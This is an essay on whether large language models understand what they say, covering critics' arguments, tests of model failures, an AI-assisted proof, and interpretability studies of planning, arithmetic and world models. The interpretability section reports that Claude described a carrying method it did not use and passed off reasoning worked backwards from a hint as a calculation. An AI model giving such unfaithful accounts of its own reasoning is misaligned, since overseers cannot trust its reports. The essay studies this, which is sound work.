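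Bender and Koller's main argument does not depend on how good a model's answers are. Their bear example supports a separate claim, that a system without meaning will eventually give an answer that exposes the lack, and this claim has not held up well. The octopus heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model is trained on what huge numbers of people have written about bears. Current chatbots answer A's question with usable advice. Bender and Koller can reply that a model may reproduce advice about sticks without knowing what a stick is. But then neither GPT-2's failure nor the success of later models is evidence for or against their main argument.

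In January 2022, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, made a similar prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains something so obvious. Within about a year, models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than LeCun expected, including facts that nobody states directly.

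Lupyan (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, asks whether it is a coincidence that training on language gave networks such a wide range of abilities. If it isn't, language may carry much of the structure of what people talk about, which would weaken the claim that text is only form. It still wouldn't show how a word in a model comes to refer to a particular thing in the world, rather than just fitting into the right pattern among other words.

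Some philosophers and psychologists think a word's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a group who argue, on this basis, that language models capture important aspects of meaning. Anyone who accepts this theory rejects Bender and Koller's definition, and no experiment on a model will decide between the two. The definition also matters less for mechanistic understanding, since a system could represent and use the fact that ice floats even if a philosopher denied that its word "ice" referred to ice.

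The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Many current models learn from images, sound and the results of running code as well as from text. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to training on form alone, so critics who apply it to these models need to show that the extra data doesn't provide the missing connection.

Bender remains critical of the models. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call them "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that readers supply the meaning. TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* summarizes a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. In it, LeCun now grants the models some understanding but calls it "superficial" because it isn't grounded in physical reality. Brown thinks they understand, though imperfectly.

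LeCun often supports his view by calculating how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which makes about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The largest models are trained on about that much text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. The comparison supports his claim that vision is a rich source of information about the world. It doesn't show that text is too poor a source, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive and a sentence can sum up years of observation.

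### The argument from failure

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described in The Economist in June 2022 some nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. According to its answers, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them.

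Hofstadter assumed that a system with a concept of eggs would never say what eggs eat for breakfast. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this assumption a few days later. The writer told GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and to answer those with "yo be real". GPT-3 then gave this reply to Hofstadter's questions and answered ordinary ones normally.

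GPT-3 could evidently distinguish the two kinds of question, but without the instruction it had continued the text as if the question were serious. A system could therefore give the kind of absurd answer on which Hofstadter based his judgement even if it had the relevant information. Critics can fairly say that a person wouldn't need the instruction, and they can also say that GPT-3 may have detected only that the words rarely occur together. Even if both points are right, Hofstadter's questions had not shown that GPT-3 had no information about eggs.

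A year later, in a June 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He had always believed that thought depended on loops, so he had never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He said this showed he had been naive.

Besides a new impression, his reversal included a theory of thinking that the models seemed to contradict. The contradiction is less clear than he suggested. Signals pass through a language model in one direction, but each word it produces becomes part of the next input, which is a kind of loop. He also remained critical of what the models wrote. In The Atlantic the following month, he picked apart an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

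#### Measured failures

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and two colleagues, uses a systematic comparison instead of occasional questions. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme. People who can explain a rhyme scheme rarely make this mistake, so a teacher can take a pupil's explanation as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call a model's apparent understanding "potemkin" when the model correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person but fails to use the concept correctly.

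Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples of that concept. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing, the models scored 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

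This is strong evidence that how well those models defined a concept was a poor guide to whether they could apply it. It is weaker evidence that they understood nothing about the concept, because they did much better than chance. The finding also counts against Hofstadter's method. If a machine's abilities don't go together the way a person's do, examiners can't infer a general lack of understanding from one failure, just as they can't infer general understanding from one success.

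In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of increasing difficulty to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well up to a certain difficulty, but beyond it they solved almost none of the puzzles. Near that difficulty, their reasoning also started to get shorter, although they had room to continue. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

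Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that writing out every move of the Tower of Hanoi can exceed the length a model can produce, and that some models' output gave this as the reason for stopping. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, the models wrote one. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so understanding could not have helped. People who fully understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make mistakes if they had to write out a thousand moves by hand.

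One of Apple's results holds up better against these objections. A model that could produce about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi made a mistake within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. Solution length can't explain this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river-crossing puzzle is rarer on the internet, so the model may have been relying on solutions it had seen. The result supports the specific claim that the model lacked a general method for puzzles of this kind, and it is more informative than the collapse on long problems.

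#### Failures that later models no longer show

In 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. The person has a cold, can't smell the drink, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. Current models handle the story without trouble, along with Hofstadter's question about what fried eggs eat for breakfast and Bender and Koller's question about how to fend off a bear with sticks.

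When a later model succeeds where an earlier one failed, critics could still have been right about the earlier model. GPT-3 may have had no usable representation of which drinks are poisonous. But the later model's success does refute the stronger claim that no system of this type could do better. The later model may have succeeded because developers trained it on famous examples, so a new story of the same kind is a better test than the original. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reviews many reported weaknesses, but each report is about particular models at a particular time.

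### What mathematicians make of AI in 2026

Mathematicians have had the same experience with harder problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* described them as unimpressed by AI's results at the 2025 olympiad for school students. In early 2026, the magazine covered First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set problems of the kind they might give a talented graduate student, and presented the test as highlighting AI's limitations. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, still called the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

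On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within 40 days was 0.05 per cent.

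The proof is correct, and nobody has to rely on an impression to know this, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's checker and the statements that the theorems depend on through a second, independently written checker. Neither found an error.

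Alpöge's account of the work is an unusually well-informed impression. He had guided the approach, but near the end, he wrote, "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled". His main example is Claude's suggestion for how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X repetitions, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

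He is an excellent judge of whether such a suggestion is surprising and useful, and he watched it emerge during the work, not just in the finished proof. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he chose the example after he knew it had succeeded. The proof rules out the most dismissive explanation, that Claude was repeating an answer it had read, since nobody had written one. It doesn't show how Claude arrived at √X. Claude might have represented why the number has to grow with X, or it might have tried many possibilities and kept those that made progress.

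*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, reports that AI helped to resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with about a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The count therefore doesn't support some sceptics' suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. It can't show how the models found their proofs, but it removes one reason for thinking that they work by search alone.

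#### Solving and understanding

Other mathematicians accept that AI can solve major problems but object to what this does to their field. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They write that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight", and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could harm the growth of new ideas. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need to ask.

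These mathematicians want to protect their own understanding. The declaration is therefore not an argument that AI understands nothing, although the headline alone might give that impression. The medallists also write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". All the solvers then were people, so nobody had seen how often such problems could be solved without anyone gaining an insight.

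In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have always built on theorems they don't fully understand, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for results, and he questions the assumption that AI will excel only at proving theorems.

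Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports a related worry from Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding. The Riemann proof shows that mathematicians can check a result well before they understand it. Rubinstein finished his computer checks the day after the announcement. By the following day, he had also written a 265-page draft, with help from three AI systems, explaining the proof to human readers, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

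## What inspection found inside language models

Hinton, Bender and Hofstadter based their views of language models on what the models write or how they learn. Researchers have also traced how some models produce particular answers. These results can be used to check several of the experts' claims, such as the claim that a program trained to predict the next word computes nothing about later words, or that it has no internal representation of what it writes about.

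Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model, using 30 million features. Each feature is a unit that is off for most text and switches on for one kind of content, such as a particular word, a topic or a sum that ends in 5. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of which features raised or lowered which others to produce the answer. The graph describes the substitute, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

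### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A writer could produce this second line by improvising almost to the end and then looking for a word that rhymes and makes sense. Or the writer could choose "rabbit" first and build a line that leads to it. The experiment to find out which method Claude used went like this:

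1. Trace back from the word "rabbit" to the features that made it likely. Important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had switched on features for "rabbit" and "habit".
2. Suppress the "rabbit" features at the line break and let Claude write the line again. It now wrote a line ending in "habit".
3. Suppress both words and add a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. Claude wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme.
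4. Make the same change at other positions in the text. It had no effect anywhere except at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line. They made "like" more probable, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing them led Claude to use a different construction that suited "habit".

The team then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude had originally written a line about the peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the printed lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare" instead, which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

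According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team "set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" and found that it did. The result is more credible because the researchers had no wish to read a plan into an unclear graph. It also means that an expert impression was wrong, since people at the company that built the model had guessed that it wrote word by word and chose a rhyming word only at the end.

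Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the right word. Where the interventions worked, they showed that Claude represented a word it had not yet written and used it to choose the words leading up to it, much as Leela's chess network represents a future rook move. These results refute the argument that a model trained to predict the next word can consider only the next word.

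### Whether other models plan

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, and add that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples. They devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", researchers averaged a model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sick", and did the same for "pain". They multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single point in a new poem. In all but the weakest models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The words before the rhyme changed too. One model had continued a couplet about a bird's wing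 with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers shifted its activity towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in the smallest models they tested. But in most of the models, changing the activity had a strong effect only at the last word of the first line. This may just change which word the model later retrieves to rhyme with, which could happen even if the model were improvising the second line. As a partial answer to this objection, the team deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must have been leading towards it to some extent.

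Patching separates the two explanations more clearly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The probes worked in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then used patching to replace that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though the figure comes from only five pairs of poems and ranged from 40 to 90 per cent among them. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, relying throughout on the last word of the first line.

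Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, counting something as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters usually got this right, while the smallest models always chose "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the failing models' mistakes.

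The same models did much less planning in couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second line, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly seemed to choose the rhyme near the end of the second line, which is how Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to work.

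The studies disagree partly because they define planning differently, and they agree that larger models do more of it. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B both write rhyming couplets, but only Gemma was found to rely on the rhyme stored at the line break. A critic reading a couplet would therefore have little basis for saying which kind of model wrote it, even if the couplet seemed planned.

### Adding 36 and 59

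Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude adds two-digit numbers without writing anything down. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the sum as "near 92". In parallel, others responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and produced the exact last digit, 5. The team found neither memorised answers nor the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

Together these are enough, because the numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so it doesn't need to be very accurate. Claude only has to have memorised the table for adding single digits, as most people have.

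When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same rough and exact features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums in one part of its training, by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them in another.

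Barez and colleagues describe some evidence that a model has special access to its own workings, but also a 2026 study that counts against the idea. Models in that study had to predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, and did no better than when they predicted other models' settings. The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is also an unreliable guide to what happens inside it. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a supposed answer to a cosine problem it couldn't solve, it worked backwards from that answer and presented the result as a calculation.

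#### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four open models do arithmetic with a looser collection of rules. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single rule is enough to work out that 226 − 68 is 158, but many of them make 158 slightly more likely, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives.

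About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance on these problems. The team sorted 91 per cent of these important neurons by type of rule, then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because the other rules still contributed to the right answer.

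The team calls this a "bag of heuristics" and contrasts it with both memorisation and a robust algorithm. The model's mistakes fit the description. On average, the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules than those it got right, but some rules failed to activate when they should have, or contributed too little to the right answer. A correct algorithm would not fail on isolated problems in this way.

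However, these models treat any number up to 1,000 as a single token, like a word, so their input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method depends on. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The contrast with an algorithm is also weaker than it sounds, because Claude's rough estimate and last digit are rules of thumb too, and they combine into a method that gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough.

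Claude also uses these rules outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict a measurement's end time. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the publication year, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the team swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

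When Claude adds 36 and 59, it represents the approximate size of the sum and its last digit, and uses both to reach the answer. This means it isn't just recalling a memorised sum, and its explanation that it carries the 1 is wrong. That is mechanistic understanding of those two facts, but it doesn't show that Claude represents what addition is. The evidence for the four open models is even weaker.

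### Othello and models of the world

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns only about the text. A small network that learned the board game Othello became the standard case in this dispute. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of enemy discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs over, so one move can change squares all over the board.

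In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal Othello moves using only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6". They did not give it the rules or any information about the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. They then used probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity, with few errors. When they changed the activity so that a disc appeared to be the other colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

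Their probes were small neural networks, because a simple weighted sum did badly, so the probes might have been working out part of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a weighted sum works well when used to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. This is a natural way for the network to store the board, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are described as "mine" and "yours".

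Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

A network trained only to predict the next item can therefore learn about something its training data never describes. This refutes the strongest version of the claim that prediction yields only statistics about the items. But a list of Othello moves fully determines the position, whereas a newspaper article leaves out most of what was happening at the time. Bender and Koller could also reply that the network's representation of the board is still a pattern among symbols, with no connection to a physical board.

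Critics have also questioned how the network works out the board. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study which found that an Othello network relies on many separate rules of thumb. The network could still have a board inside and use these rules to fill in the squares, but the finding makes it less likely that the network has learned the general rule for turning discs over.

#### Concepts that several languages share

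Lindsey and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary language. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features turned the result into a word in the right language. When the team replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, Claude similarly gave a word for "cold".

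These features can't represent the English word "small", because the model uses them in the same way for the French "petit". That counts against the view that the model only tracks which word forms occur together, though it doesn't show that the model connects the concept of smallness to any small thing. The team also had to raise the synonym features to an unnatural level in the experiment, six times the usual one.

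#### Accurate predictions from patchy models

The network that Vafa's team trained on Manhattan taxi routes gave good directions, but its implied map included streets that don't exist. In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a network on orbits in simulated solar systems until it predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, then trained it further to output the force acting on a planet. Newton derived a single law of gravitation from orbits like these, but the network's forces didn't follow that law, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

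One reply is that the network had never needed forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so someone can know a great deal about orbits without knowing about gravity. The test shows that the network lacked Newton's law in a form it could easily use, but not that it had no representation of the orbits.

In the same study, an Othello network trained further to output the whole board often got the board wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the right one. A network that has to predict legal moves needs to distinguish positions only when their legal moves differ, so its model of the board may be accurate only in the details that affect which moves are legal.

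Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raised a broader worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained by the standard method to reproduce the finished skull. Changing a single connection in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while such changes in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because information about one part of the picture was scattered and mixed with information about the other parts.

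They suggest that large language models may have the same problem, which would explain why a model can succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one. But the trained network learned from only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for treating the mouth as a separate part. A language model is trained on the same facts in millions of contexts, so it benefits more from storing them once. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 isn't fractured in this sense, because it works in tables and references as well as sums. It is unknown whether most of Claude's knowledge is like that feature.

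Researchers have used probes to read facts such as the location of a city from a language model's activity, and have taken this as a sign of an internal map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compared such probes with a simple predictor that used only the group each item belonged to. The predictor captured at least 96 per cent of the variation, and within each group the language models improved only modestly on simple word associations. On this evidence, accurate probes are not enough to show that a language model has an internal map, though it may still have one.

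### Why a false answer can be misleading

Hofstadter inferred from GPT-3's absurd answers that there were no concepts behind them. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude that makes this kind of inference unreliable. When someone asks Claude a question, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. If the question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them, and Claude answers.

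When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, Claude said it didn't know. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said that he played chess. Claude can also give a false answer without any interference if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In that case it can register its own ignorance but misjudges whether it knows the answer. An observer who saw only the answer might conclude that the model can't tell knowledge from invention.

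This finding comes from a different model than GPT-3, so it doesn't explain GPT-3's answer to Hofstadter about fried eggs. But it shows that a model can have relevant information and still give an answer that seems to prove it has none, as Leela did when it found a checkmate and played something else.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small or old by 2026 standards. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence of something like a shared workspace in more recent versions of Claude. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe it as a set of reportable contents in a band of the model's middle layers. At any moment, this set includes a few concepts that the model is using but isn't necessarily about to write.

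In one experiment, the researchers interfered with the concept "Spanish" in this workspace. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the method, this disrupted the model's ability to report a text's language and reason about it, but not its automatic processing of the language. A model can apparently use the same fact in two ways, and lose one while keeping the other. If that is common, it could help explain why some models define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. It would also mean that asking whether a model "has" a fact is too simple, because the fact may be available for one purpose but not another.

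The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory of the human brain. They questioned the Anthropic team while it was writing its report, and the team changed the report partly in response. Experts in the human mind contribute more by questioning researchers than by chatting with the model, because their questions lead to new experiments. The title of Dehaene and Naccache's paper raises the question of consciousness, which the experiments can't settle.

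Anthropic's method picks out combinations of directions in the network's activity that correspond to words. Another commentator, who wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* at the company's request, hopes that these combinations approximate the space in which the model reasons, but warns that the two are not the same. The method could miss a thought that has no word for it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Observers will probably have less evidence to judge from in future, because more of the reasoning can be seen only by inspecting the model's internals.

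### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute network doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, and it leaves out what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes Anthropic's researchers several hours.

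The experiments show that certain mechanisms exist, but give little idea of how common they are. A success rate of a quarter doesn't mean that Claude plans or reasons in a quarter of its answers. The cases that the tools can explain may be unusually orderly, and the unexplained ones may contain planning that the tools can't detect.

Inspection also relies on researchers' impressions. To name a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly and decides what they have in common. The researcher must judge, for example, whether the feature stands for rabbits, small animals or words ending in "-it". The researchers then group similar features by hand, and describe the resulting diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that their types of arithmetic rule are subjective, since they chose types that people could recognise.

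A researcher's impression of what a feature represents is easier to test than a grandmaster's impression of a chess program. Lindsey and colleagues labeled the features before they intervened, so each label implied a prediction that could fail. Swapping the feature labeled "Texas" for the one labeled "California" changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, which would not have happened if the "Texas" feature had stood for cowboys.

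Labels without such tests deserve much less trust. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed this in 2025 by applying a popular method for extracting features to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic system scored the features by checking how well a verbal description predicted when each one was active. The scores were similar to those for features from trained networks. The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network responds differently to "rabbit" and "green", so the method can find a feature that is active only for "rabbit".

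The finding undermines the argument that a network must represent a concept because researchers have found a feature with a sensible name, since they are almost as likely to find one in a network that has learned nothing. It does not undermine the rhyming experiment, because such a network can't write a couplet, let alone rewrite one so that it leads naturally to "green". Heap and colleagues also found signs that features in trained networks are more abstract and less closely tied to single words.

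The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say their team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic and attributes it mainly to the immediate needs of safety work. A complete account of how a current model works is therefore unlikely soon, and arguments about understanding will have to rely on studies of particular facts and tasks.

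### "Mere pattern matching" and "real understanding"

In one of the simplest experiments in their study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A sceptic might say that the model needs no knowledge of geography, because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear together. An admirer might say that it worked out which state Dallas is in and then recalled that state's capital.

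The graph contained the admirer's two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not have produced. But the graph also contained the sceptic's shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and Claude was using both routes at once.

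If "mere pattern matching" means that only learned associations connect the words of the question to the words of the answer, it is a false description of this answer, the rhyme and the sum. The description is harder to refute if it covers any process that a network learned from regularities in text. But that includes the step through Texas, so calling the process pattern matching is then no reason to deny that the model represents where Dallas is.

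"Real understanding" is no better as a general description. If it means a single coherent picture of a subject that the model applies wherever relevant, the evidence suggests that the Manhattan network lacks it and that Llama3-8B lacks it for arithmetic. Nobody has shown that Claude has it. The experiments support only the narrower claim that some models represent some facts and use them to produce their answers, often alongside cruder methods. A reader who sees only the answer "Austin" can't tell how much each contributed.

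## When intuition about what lies behind an output can be trusted

In some jobs, experts judge hidden causes from outward signs and are usually right. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Other experts feel equally sure and are wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt he understood each candidate.

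In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Gary Klein used cases like these to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of professionals such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his on errors, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned, and this supplies the judgement. Intuition is therefore skilled only if the environment contains cues that go reliably with whatever the expert is judging, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The cues don't have to be perfect. A poker player can lose a hand after a good bet, but good bets make money over many hands.

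People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found poor judgement had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.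 Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

Experts can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how sure they feel. People tend to be confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and redundant. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring confidence and asking how regular the environment is and how the expert learned about it.

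### Four judgements about machines

A grandmaster judging whether a move is strong meets both conditions. Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and they lose games when they misjudge a position. Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. Chess programs have made this less true. World champions who were tested before studying AlphaZero's ideas found its move in only a quarter of the positions.

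A grandmaster who judges how a program found a move usually gets no feedback on that judgment. The move may also be an unreliable clue, because different mechanisms can produce the same move. She may therefore be good at judging moves but much worse at judging how a program found them. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

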